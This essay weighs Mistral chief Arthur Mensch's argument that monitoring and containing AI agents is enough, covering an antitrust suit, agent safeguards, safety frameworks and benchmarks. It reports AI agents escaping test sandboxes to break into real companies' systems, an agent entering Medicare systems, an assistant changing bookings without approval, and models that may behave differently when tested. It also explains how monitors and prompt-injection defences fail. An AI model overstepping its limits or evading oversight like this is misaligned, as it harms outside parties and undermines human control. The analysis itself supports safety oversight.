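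David Sacks wanted less regulation. He agreed with Kersting that the companies were acting in their own interest, but he objected to the government approval process he suspected them of wanting. A law that gave an agency power over frontier models would go some way toward satisfying Kersting and confirming Sacks's fears. Emil Michael, who had complained of fearmongering, works at the Pentagon, which had been in a dispute with Anthropic. Philippe Latombe, the French inquiry's chairman, was already asking Mensch about that dispute when Mensch testified in May. Sacks and Michael had no reason to help Mistral, so their agreement with Mensch is more interesting than Lescure's, though officials who want AI to advance quickly have their own reasons to dislike calls for caution.

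Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had more reason than any of them to be angry with OpenAI. He too opposed a slowdown, writing on X that it was time "to accelerate", but he endorsed Amodei's proposal to embed independent evaluators in AI companies. Delangue's position suits his company as well as Amodei's suits Anthropic. Hugging Face distributes other developers' models, especially open ones, so it would lose business if fewer new models appeared. Evaluators at OpenAI would cost Hugging Face nothing and might have prevented the attack on its servers. But Delangue's position also shows that someone who rejects the slowdown can accept another part of the plan on its merits.

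### The antitrust suit

The consumers suing over the slowdown accuse the leading companies of harming their own customers. They filed the suit on 18 September in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). SpaceXAI, one of the four defendants, is Musk's AI business. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they are from Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

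The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if models improve more slowly than they would under competition. They date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with him. They say it began with a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

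That July statement also contains the best innocent explanation for acting together. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others and makes the world little safer, because the others don't slow down. Each company may want all of them to slow down but be unwilling to go first. Companies that fix prices are in a similar position, so a court can't tell a safety agreement from a cartel just by noting that the members wanted to act together.

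The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that antitrust law did not forbid railways from running a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even though the railways wanted to damage their competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for rules to hold Mistral back, as Mensch suspects, that would ordinarily be legal.

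A private agreement gets much less protection, even when its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that the cheapest engineers would design unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left arguments for an exemption to Congress. The AI companies could not defend such an agreement just by arguing that their fears are justified, so Amodei had reason to ask for a waiver.

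The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement and that it harmed them. Three executives who praise a rival's essay may each have decided to do so independently, although Lehane's remark that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks helps the plaintiffs. Harm may be harder to show. On 21 September, Imperatrice (2026), in *Anthropic appelle à ralentir la course à l’IA*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic was considering a new model in response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that feels it has to respond to a rival's product is still competing, which benefits its subscribers.

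When the Associated Press reported the suit on 19 September, the four companies had not responded to its request for comment, and the nationwide class was only a proposal. The suit gives Mensch's charge limited support in any case, because a conspiracy among the leaders to improve their products slowly would harm their customers but help a competitor that stayed outside it.

### What a motive proves

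A company's motive doesn't determine whether its warning is true. A tyre seller who says a customer's tyres are worn out wants to sell new ones but may still be right, and the customer can check the tread. Most people can't inspect a frontier model, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever issues the warning, and the motive matters to that decision.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes. Suppose also that a company chief would have a 90% chance of warning about the danger if it were real and a 60% chance if it were not, because the warning is also good for business. Hearing the warning should then multiply the odds of danger, initially 1 to 4, by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which raises the 20% to about 27%. If the warning instead came from someone with nothing to gain, who would have a 90% chance of giving it if the danger were real but only a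 10% chance if it were not, the factor would be 9 and the 20% would rise to about 69%. The figures are invented, but they show why a self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger and no evidence of safety.

The same reasoning applies to people who play down the danger. Mistral is trying to catch up, so Mensch would probably oppose a slowdown whether or not frontier models were dangerous, which makes his reassurance weak evidence too. It makes sense to give both men's opinions little weight and listen to people who have less at stake.

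Some of those people are very worried. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make today's models possible, signed the 2023 letter as a university professor. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. Estado de Minas mentions two employees who had recently left large AI developers over what they saw as a threat to humanity, and people who give up such jobs usually lose money. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer in the antitrust suit, Nick Rowley, also told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety. Rowley isn't neutral, because he is trying to win a case against the companies, but he has no reason to help them sell shares.

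The people who hold these opinions read the same research and sometimes work together, so their opinions aren't independent, and it would be wrong to multiply by the factor of 9 once for every signature on a letter. Other researchers without a stake in the companies consider the danger remote. But Mensch can't dismiss the concern as his rivals' marketing when people who dislike those rivals share it.

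The companies' motives deserve more weight when they draft rules against a danger than when they describe it. Their motives don't affect whether the danger is real, but could lead them to adjust a threshold or an exemption in their own favour, and few readers would notice. Kersting's complaint about who picks the inspectors is still a good one even if Amodei is right about everything they might find.

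## Containing and monitoring AI agents, the remedy Mensch proposes

Mensch proposes that each company using AI agents limit what the agents can access and monitor what they do. This would require no outside inspectors or agreement between rivals. It is sound advice for ordinary business work, and government security agencies give much the same advice. It is less certain to be enough for the companies that build and test the most capable models, and most of the summer's incidents arose in such tests.

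### An invoice agent at work

Suppose a wholesaler receives 10,000 invoices a month and uses an agent to reconcile them. The agent fetches each invoice from a mailbox, reads the supplier, the items and the total, and looks up the matching order and delivery note. If everything agrees, it enters the invoice in the accounts for payment; otherwise, it asks a member of staff.

Mistral's *Workflows* describes a similar task, in which an ordinary program fixes the order of the steps and calls the AI model only to read the invoice. This design is itself a safeguard, because the model can't skip a step. But it works only when the company knows the steps in advance. An agent that argues with suppliers about missing goods needs more freedom, so the other safeguards matter more.

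Before the agent starts, the wholesaler sets its permissions. The agent needs to read one mailbox and the order records and add entries to the accounts. It doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details, delete records or release money. Tight permissions limit the damage whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a faulty model or a fraudster. They can't prevent misuse of the access the job requires, since an agent allowed to enter invoices can still enter a wrong one.

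In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe a hypothetical company that gives its purchasing agent overly broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews this access only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The company's careless decision about permissions therefore also weakens its monitoring.

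The agent opens files from strangers, so the wholesaler runs it in a sandbox, where a harmful file or a mistaken command damages only a temporary machine. But the agent needs a connection to the accounts, which are outside the sandbox, so isolation doesn't prevent it from making a wrong entry there. Network limits can restrict the machine to the mail server, the order records and the accounts, which keeps the agent out of other companies' systems. These limits depend on the security of the permitted services, however. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could contact a package store that did.

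The invoices an agent reads are written by outsiders and may contain instructions intended for the agent. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A filter can block some suspicious text before it reaches the model, but it will pass a normal-looking invoice for goods that never arrived. Comparing the invoice with the delivery notes should catch it.

Software logs what the agent reads, which tools it uses and what they return. The logs help staff find out what happened and correct it, but they don't stop the agent. Staff can stop it if they respond to an automatic alert. The wholesaler might ask for an alert whenever the agent enters the details of a bank account that the company has never paid.

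Alerts take up staff time, and most of them may be false. Suppose the agent handles 5 of the 10,000 invoices in a harmful way, and the alert system catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

real alerts = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100

About one alert in 23 is real. At ten minutes per alert, staff spend more than 17 hours a month on alerts, and after a few weeks they may expect every one to be false. The wholesaler can make the system less sensitive, but it will miss more harmful cases.

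In Mistral's example, whether a person must approve a payment depends on the invoice's total, which spares reviewers from approving thousands of payments. This catches a large mistake, but not a series of small ones or a large one that the reviewer approves without reading. According to TechInformed, the agencies want a person to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, and would hold an agent's request to delete logs until somebody has reviewed it.

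Finally, staff need a way to stop the agent, preferably one that also cancels its credentials. This prevents further damage but doesn't recover money already lost, and it works only if someone has the authority to use it and is willing to.

A small Australian case shows why the order of these safeguards matters. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Requiring approval before each change would probably have prevented the harm, which even a perfect log would only have recorded.

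### What Mistral supplies

Constantin reported Mensch's statement that Mistral gives monitoring systems to the businesses it works with. This is true of its larger customers, but the systems are less complete than Mensch implied. Mistral's *Observability* describes the main product, which records an agent's work as "traces", step-by-step accounts of each request. The product is still a public preview, available only to customers on the Enterprise plan. Smaller companies, which probably have the fewest security staff, must do without it or buy something else.

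Enterprise customers also have to check which of their agents the system covers. The table follows Mistral's *Send traces*.

| Mistral product | Does it send traces? |
|---|---|
| Workflows and managed agents | Yes, unless the customer turns tracing off |
| Software kits for building one's own agents | Only after the customer's developers turn tracing on; they must add their own tools' activity by hand |
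| Vibe Work, an assistant for office tasks | Only after an administrator turns tracing on |
| Vibe Code, a programming agent, in the terminal or the browser | No |

Mistral keeps traces for 30 days, which is short for an investigation. Anthropic began its search in July for break-ins that dated back to April, and OpenAI had recorded the Medicare entry by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. If both companies had only had 30-day traces, the detailed evidence would have been gone by then. A Mistral customer can probably store copies elsewhere, since the traces use an open standard, but it has to arrange this beforehand. Mistral also keeps an audit log of events such as a change to an agent or an agent's use of an outside tool, according to its *Audit logs reference*.

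A customer can have another AI model score live activity against criteria the customer sets. The scoring happens after Mistral has received the trace and outside the path of the request, so it may warn the wholesaler about a bad payment but can't stop it. Mistral's guardrails can block, but according to its *Moderation & Guardrailing*, they check only the text going into the model, for categories such as violence, self-harm and attempts to get round the model's rules. None of them checks what the agent does with the accounts.

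Mistral's permissions are stronger. Its connectors link agents to outside software such as email and payment services, and an administrator can switch individual functions on or off for each team. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026) gives the example of a finance team whose agents can reach internal data but not the open web. Automated jobs can run under their own identity instead of that of the employee who set them up. The document is a sales announcement, but it describes specific settings that a customer can check, and they would suit the invoice agent well.

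The browser version of Vibe Code is less restricted. According to Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, each session gets an isolated machine that Mistral deletes afterwards, but the machine can contact the internet, and customers can't yet choose which sites it reaches. Mistral's *Security* warns of prompt injection and advises users to watch the agent's activity as it runs and review the code before accepting it. This leaves the monitoring to people who presumably use an agent so that they don't have to watch. Customers who want firmer limits can run the agent on their own computer, for instance in an isolated environment from the software company Docker. That environment enforces network rules and keeps the customer's real access key away from the agent.

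Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop* explains how developers can list the functions that need a person's approval before they run. Any function they forget to list runs without approval. In an example in Mistral's *Waiting for Conditions*, the program waits up to 24 hours and doesn't go ahead if nobody approves, which is a sensible default.

Vibe Work normally asks before it sends, changes or deletes anything in an outside system. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* advertises that "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it." But the same page describes an "Always allow" option that lets Vibe Work repeat a type of action without asking again. A user who chooses it for sending email approves future messages before they are written. Mistral sensibly recommends keeping approval on for risky functions, but its claim is true only for customers who follow that advice.

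Mistral is more open about the limits on stopping an agent. Vibe Work has a stop button, but Mistral gives "no guarantee" that it will interrupt an action in progress. According to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, sessions in the browser version of Vibe Code could last 24 hours when it came out on 28 May, and users could not cancel or interrupt them. Mistral planned to add both controls. Mistral's workflows end after an hour unless the customer sets another limit.

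The competitors Mensch probably had in mind sell similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks and pauses for human approval. Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* reports that Anthropic's managed agents come with sandboxes, limited permissions and tracing. Monitoring is therefore not a particular strength of Mistral's. But the summer's lapses are harder to excuse because both companies were selling customers the kind of protection that was missing or ineffective in their own tests.

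### Customers' agents and developers' tests

Mensch was describing a company that gives an agent a known job and can keep the model's own safety filters, grant few permissions and require approval for anything unusual. A developer testing what a new model can do may remove the filters, provide powerful tools and ask the model to attack software. Nobody could approve each step in the more than 141,000 test runs that Anthropic later searched, and testing an agent with hardly any permissions would show little about what it can do. The developer therefore has to rely on isolation, network limits, alerts and being ready to stop the test.

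In Anthropic's three cases, a working network limit would have been enough, because a machine with no route to the internet can't attack a real company. Anthropic mistakenly believed it had such a limit. That belief probably weakened the monitoring too, because people have less reason to watch an agent on a network they think is closed.

OpenAI's isolation also failed, but its monitoring produced the 27 June alert, which staff read without stopping the test. Better software would have made little difference that day, but a rule requiring staff to stop the test would have helped. OpenAI has since introduced one.

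The Medicare case is closer to what Mensch described, because the agent was doing ordinary research on the public web. A short list of permitted sites would have made that research impossible. It would have been more useful to pause the agent automatically after several refusals from websites, so that a person could decide whether it should continue. The wholesaler's task is easier because an invoice agent does not need to visit a health agency's website.

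OpenAI and Anthropic both later reconstructed these events from records they already had. Somebody needed to read those records sooner and act on them. Mensch's emphasis on "the right monitoring" is fair if it includes the people who respond, but selling a company software is easier than giving its staff the time and authority to interrupt a project.

### Downloaded models

These safeguards work only where somebody runs them. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can connect it to tools without permissions, logs or human approval, and the developer would not know. Mistral's *Documentation* lists the company's newest large model, Mistral Large 4, as open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic can watch how customers use their hosted models and close an account once they notice misuse.

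A downloaded model's only built-in safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests, and this varies greatly. *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition* (Constantin, 2026) reports tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, on offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. In research by Anthropic, small open models copied themselves across cheap Android television boxes. These results show that some downloaded models depend entirely on the safeguards that their users add. However, they don't cover Mistral's models, and a refusal test is weak evidence of whether an agent will respect limits during a harmless task.

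Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, concluded that open models are riskier "by definition". He sells a competing product, and his claim is too broad. Amodei himself considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A careful company can also contain an open model more strictly than a hosted one, because it can run the model on a machine with no outside connection. In July, Hugging Face benefited from an open model that would help it defend itself. The problem is careless or malicious users, and no monitoring product that Mistral sells to businesses can reach them.

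### Whether containment is enough as models improve

The case for Mensch's remedy is strong for the agents that ordinary businesses use now. The known incidents involved failures that companies can already correct, such as an open connection and an alert that led to no action. Slowing AI development would not have closed the connection. The security agencies also treat AI agents as part of normal computer security and recommend familiar measures, including limited access, several layers of defence and continuous monitoring. But they also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a condition that a seller of agents is less likely to stress. Matching invoices might qualify if a person releases the payments, but running a company's finances would not.

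The case for slowing down concerns later models. Sandboxes, like all software, have flaws. OpenAI's agents found some in the package store, and a more capable model would presumably find more. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations and may bypass instructions to achieve their goals. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the developer can learn less from good results about how the model will behave in actual use.

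A small loss in each safeguard can add up to a large one. Suppose three independent safeguards each stop 90% of harmful actions. The share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If a more capable model reduces each safeguard to 70%, the share becomes

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 27 in 1,000

The company would then need six such safeguards to get back below 1 in 1,000. Safeguards are seldom independent, as the agencies' purchasing agent showed, so the real risk could be higher. Better models can also improve the defence, by finding flaws before an agent does or by reading logs that no person has time to read. It is unclear whether attack or defence will gain more, and Mensch has given no reason to expect that defence will.

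Amodei's extra time would help only if developers spent it on better safeguards. They can also combine the two remedies. In August OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards and had paused some of its training.

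## Mistral's own safety practice and commercial stake

Mensch accuses his rivals of carelessness with AI agents, and Mistral develops agents too. No break-in by a Mistral agent has become public. But Mistral publishes much less than OpenAI or Anthropic about how it tests its models for danger, so outsiders can't tell whether it has been more careful or just luckier. This lack of information affects how much anyone should trust Mensch's assurance that containment and monitoring are enough, though it doesn't excuse what happened at the other two companies.

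Even a careless company could easily have a clean record. Anthropic learned of its own break-ins only by searching old records. Suppose another developer had the same rate of break-ins, about one in 23,500 test runs, but had carried out only 10,000 runs. Its chance of having had no break-in at all would be

(1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 0.65, or 65%

Mistral also runs hacking tests. When it announced its newest model, Large 4, on 6 October, it reported that the model had solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. If Mistral searched its own records as Anthropic did and published the results, that would support Mensch's accusation far better than the absence of a scandal does.

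### What Mistral publishes about safety

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for, and at what point it will add safeguards or stop. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to publish one by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Mistral had not done so by 3 June 2026, the last day covered by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it rates nine AI companies twice a year.

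| As of 3 June 2026 | Mistral | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published tests of its leading model for help with biological weapons and for hacking | None found for Large 3 | Yes, for Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, for GPT-5.5 |
| Published description of how its models should behave | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published policy for whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes |
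| Answered the institute's survey | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lets customers run its leading model on their own machines | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get help with weapons from Opus 4.7, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model against a simulated company network. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 virology questions and 15 imitation networks to attack. OpenAI concluded that the model was highly capable in both biology and hacking, which requires extra safeguards under its framework. If a developer doesn't run such tests, or doesn't publish them, the public can't tell when its models reach that point.

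The rivals' frameworks have serious weaknesses too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies have weakened key commitments. According to the index, Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. The frameworks also didn't prevent either company's failures this summer. But publishing a framework lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its promises, and Mistral hasn't published its own.

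Mistral has made firmer promises in Europe. The European Commission lists Mistral and Anthropic among the signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI has signed it as well. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that may pose a systemic risk, and Large 4 has very probably passed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for these. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, and even at a modest 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, they would need only

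10²⁵ ÷ (3,800 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.6 million seconds, or 76 days

The chips belong to a recent generation and are probably faster than that.

The safety chapter requires a developer to adopt a framework, but a signatory can give the full document to the Commission's AI Office without publishing it. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public hasn't seen. That would be better than none, but a company that downloads a Mistral model couldn't read it. Under the code, a developer should also make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare entry at least 29 days after its security team recorded it, though lawyers could dispute whether a European code covers what an internal model does in Australia.

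CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might shape what the rest of the world expects of frontier developers. If it does, courts could use it to decide what a reasonably careful AI company does, and Mistral would face the same test as the competitors it calls negligent. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now request information and order a recall, though a recall of Large 4 would not reach copies already downloaded.

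### The safety evidence for Large 4

When Mistral released Large 4's weights on 29 October, it also reported that the model had refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate among the open models it tested. Mistral ran the tests itself, using requests from three public test sets. Among rival open models, Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%.

This is a good result, but it has little to do with the failures Mensch was complaining about. Over the summer, agents attacked outside systems without being asked to, and a model that refuses every request from a criminal could still do the same.

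The figure also applies to the model as Mistral released it, and users can retrain the model to refuse less. The Future of Life Institute found no protection against such retraining in Large 3, Mistral's previous large model.

Mistral did take one sensible precaution. In the three weeks between the preview on 6 October and the release of the weights, it let security companies, selected partners and state authorities test the model for dangers, with some of its restrictions removed. But Mistral kept training the model during that time, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well an agent completes command-line tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. Testers who began on 6 October therefore started with a considerably weaker agent than the one Mistral released.

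### Mistral's grade in the AI Safety Index

Mistral came last of the nine companies in the institute's July 2026 index, with an F and a score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The highest grade was Anthropic's C+ (2.66), and OpenAI got a C (2.28). Mistral got an F in five of the index's six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, and existential safety (preparation for AI that might escape human control). It got a D− in the sixth, information sharing.

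The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 points, and seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew best. The experts could choose how much weight to give each point within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then overall. It advised Mistral to publish a framework, improve its weak results in safety tests, and explain how it would keep control of advanced AI. It called Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about frontier risks, and noted that Mistral disclaims responsibility for how its military customers use its products.

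Mensch has some grounds for objecting to this grade. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, so it disagrees with him about slowing down. It also awards some points for opinions, such as warning of catastrophe or supporting a ban on superintelligence, so a company loses marks if its leaders say such warnings are exaggerated. But most of these points fall under existential safety and information sharing, and Mistral also received an F in each of the other four areas.

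The institute relies mostly on public evidence and admits that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one, so Mistral might have better safeguards than its grade implies. Mistral could have described them in the 35-question survey but didn't reply.

The closing date is a bigger problem for this comparison. The experts received their evidence on 3 June, before anyone outside OpenAI or Anthropic knew about the summer's break-ins. The index therefore shows that these companies tested and published more than Mistral did, but not that they ran those tests safely, which in several cases they didn't.

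### Safety tests of Mistral's models

The index also includes test results for each company's models. The results below were collected from outside research groups in May 2026. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's rules.

| Test | What it measures | Mistral Large 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (best 1) | Average of five tests of harmful and biased answers | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
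| HarmBench, one of those five (best 1) | Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| AIR-Bench (best 1) | Share of 5,694 improper requests that the model refuses | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Agent Red Teaming (best 0) | Weakness against misuse and prompt injection | 90.9 | 44.5 | 41.5 |
| MASK (best 0) | Readiness to lie under pressure | 58.6 | 17.1 | 9.9 |
| TextQuests (best 0) | Needless harm done in text adventure games | 19.5 | 20.8 | 24.4 |

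Large 3 did slightly better than its American rivals in the adventure games and much worse in everything else. The result for agents is the most relevant to Mensch's remark. An agent that reads invoices needs to withstand prompt injection, and Large 3 scored about twice as badly on this test as Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. xAI's and DeepSeek's models scored about the same as Mistral's, but a company that uses its control over its agents as a selling point should do better than average.

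The first row is probably unfair to Mistral. BBQ, one of the five tests in HELM Safety, measures social bias using questions with three possible answers. Mistral's Large 3 got 14% right, though guessing would give about 33%, and Google's Gemini got none right. Scores that low suggest that the models gave their answers in a form the marking software didn't recognise. The average that the index prints for Gemini, 0.87, matches the average of its other four scores, without the zero. Leaving BBQ out of Mistral's average too would raise it from 0.67 to about 0.81, close to the averages of two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but wouldn't change Mistral's poor HarmBench result.

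Older tests gave conflicting results. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (May 2025) compared two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which read both images and text, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found the Pixtral models highly vulnerable to producing material about child sexual exploitation and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt AI sells safety tools, so it benefits from alarming results. By contrast, the industry group MLCommons rated Mistral's November 2024 large model "Very Good" on its French-language test. That rating covered the model with a filter on its answers, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. MLCommons also cautions that a good result means only that its test found no critical weakness.

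Mistral has since replaced all these models. If its figure for Large 4 is right, that model is much better than they were at refusing requests for help with hacking. An outside group would have to repeat the agent and jailbreak tests on Large 4 to show whether it has improved on those too.

### How far behind Mistral is

In the September interview, Mensch said that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would narrow it "very significantly". A week later, Mistral released a preview of that model, Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time.

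Three weeks of extra training narrowed the gap between Mistral's Large 4 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by more than a third. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports a score of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The preview of Large 4 was 33 percentage points behind that, and the finished model was 20 points behind. Large 4 still fails about 59% of the tasks.

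Professional graders saw a wider gap, preferring Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases in a blind comparison of answers to programming tasks. To its credit, Mistral published this result itself. The same graders preferred Large 4 to three leading Chinese open models, though by smaller margins. The testing company Artificial Analysis rated the preview about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but Nolan reports that a task cost over four times as much as it did on comparable open models. Mistral has since made the model more economical.

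Mistral comes closest to the American developers in hacking, but one of its comparisons is misleading. In October it boasted that Large 4 had the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test that asks a model to reproduce a real security flaw and then repair it. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so their scores mostly reflect what their developers allow, not what the models can do. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, also told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular". Yet on Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, Large 4 scores 51% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 57%.

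Cybench is a fairer comparison. Large 4 scored 93% in October, close to the 96% that Anthropic had reported by early June for Opus 4.7 on a slightly smaller set of exercises. That would put Mistral at least four months behind. But both scores are near the maximum, so Cybench can't measure how far the best American models have moved ahead since.

Mensch's first claim is therefore defensible if he measures the lead in months, but hard to defend if he means the quality of the work a customer would get today. "Very significantly" is generous but not absurd. Stock told Nolan that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The small cluster makes the result more impressive and helps explain why Mistral wants to buy so many more chips. Its American competitors have also kept advancing, with OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

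### What Mistral stands to gain

Mistral raised its 3 billion euros on 8 September, and its valuation reached 21 billion euros that month, according to Constantin, up from the 11.7 billion quoted in June. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more capital. It would find it hard to tell its new investors that it had decided to develop its models more slowly.

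Mensch has made the case against closed models as part of his sales pitch since at least July, when he wrote on LinkedIn that their providers were gaining "immense leverage" over customers. Stan noted that Mensch offered no evidence for his most serious charge, that providers use customers' information to choose whom to compete with.

Mistral's record on training data is less flattering than the July post suggests. According to the index, Mistral by default trains its models on what users type, unless they have enterprise accounts or paid developer access. OpenAI also exempts its enterprise customers by default. Open models do have a real advantage, since a company that runs one on its own machines shares no data with the provider. But while Mistral advertises Large 4's "clear lineage from inception to release", Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company a zero in December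 2025 on disclosure of how it acquires its training data.

In October Mensch turned to European governments. In a LinkedIn essay titled *Build or surrender*, he called it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China. Five days later he gave his warning about "leftovers". He argued that Europe had made the same mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than 260 billion euros a year. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agreed that Europe needs its own models. Von der Leyen and the head of the legal software company Legora thought there was more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it.

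Mensch has a good argument here, regardless of who profits from it. In June, an American export order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks, and customers who depended on them could do nothing about it. No government can cut off a model that a company has already downloaded. Stock says customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries now mainly ask for continuity.

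On 13 November, Mensch addressed the leaders of the EU's member states at an informal summit. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, he told them that Europe had the technology and talent to lead in AI but needed speed, capital and closer coordination, and that decisions in the next two years would shape the industry for a decade. The leaders were discussing both how to develop AI and how to protect citizens from it, and they also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who has no AI model to sell. Mensch's company would be among the first to benefit from the faster public action he was asking for.

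Both sides also make money from the fear of hacking. Dotan and colleagues observed in September that alarm over AI helped sell cyber-defence tools, which they expected to become a major business for OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral has entered the same market. Although Mensch complains about the marketing of fear, his company uses some of it too, advertising Large 4 as "Trusted by Defenders" and stressing that criminals are using its competitors' models for attacks.

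### Whether weaker models need fewer safeguards

Mistral's best defence is that a less capable model can do less harm, so its developer can reasonably spend less on safeguards. OpenAI's framework and the EU's AI Act both follow this principle. Under Hand's formula, a weaker model justifies fewer precautions because both the probability and the size of the loss are lower. Mistral may therefore have lost points on the index for leaving out some tests that Large 3 didn't need.

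Mistral can add that its open models have so far given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Without Large 4, a criminal could still have downloaded GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that is about as good at programming and, in Mistral's test, refuses fewer malicious requests. The danger Large 4 adds is then much smaller than the total danger of what it can do.

This defence is already weak for hacking. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about the same as Large 4 on Cybench, got into a real company's database during Anthropic's tests. It used only basic methods, which don't require the best model in the world. The precautions that would have prevented the break-in also take so little effort that a developer would need them even for a fairly weak agent.

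The defence would fail altogether if Mistral caught up with its rivals. Its most capable model would then be as dangerous as theirs, and possibly the first open one at that level, so the comparison with Chinese models would no longer help. Mistral would also need to test its models better than OpenAI does, because it can't recall published weights.

Mensch can't rely on this defence while telling investors and governments that the American lead is small. If he believes what he said in October about catching up within months, Mistral needs to start testing its models for the most dangerous abilities now and let outsiders see the results before it releases its next model.
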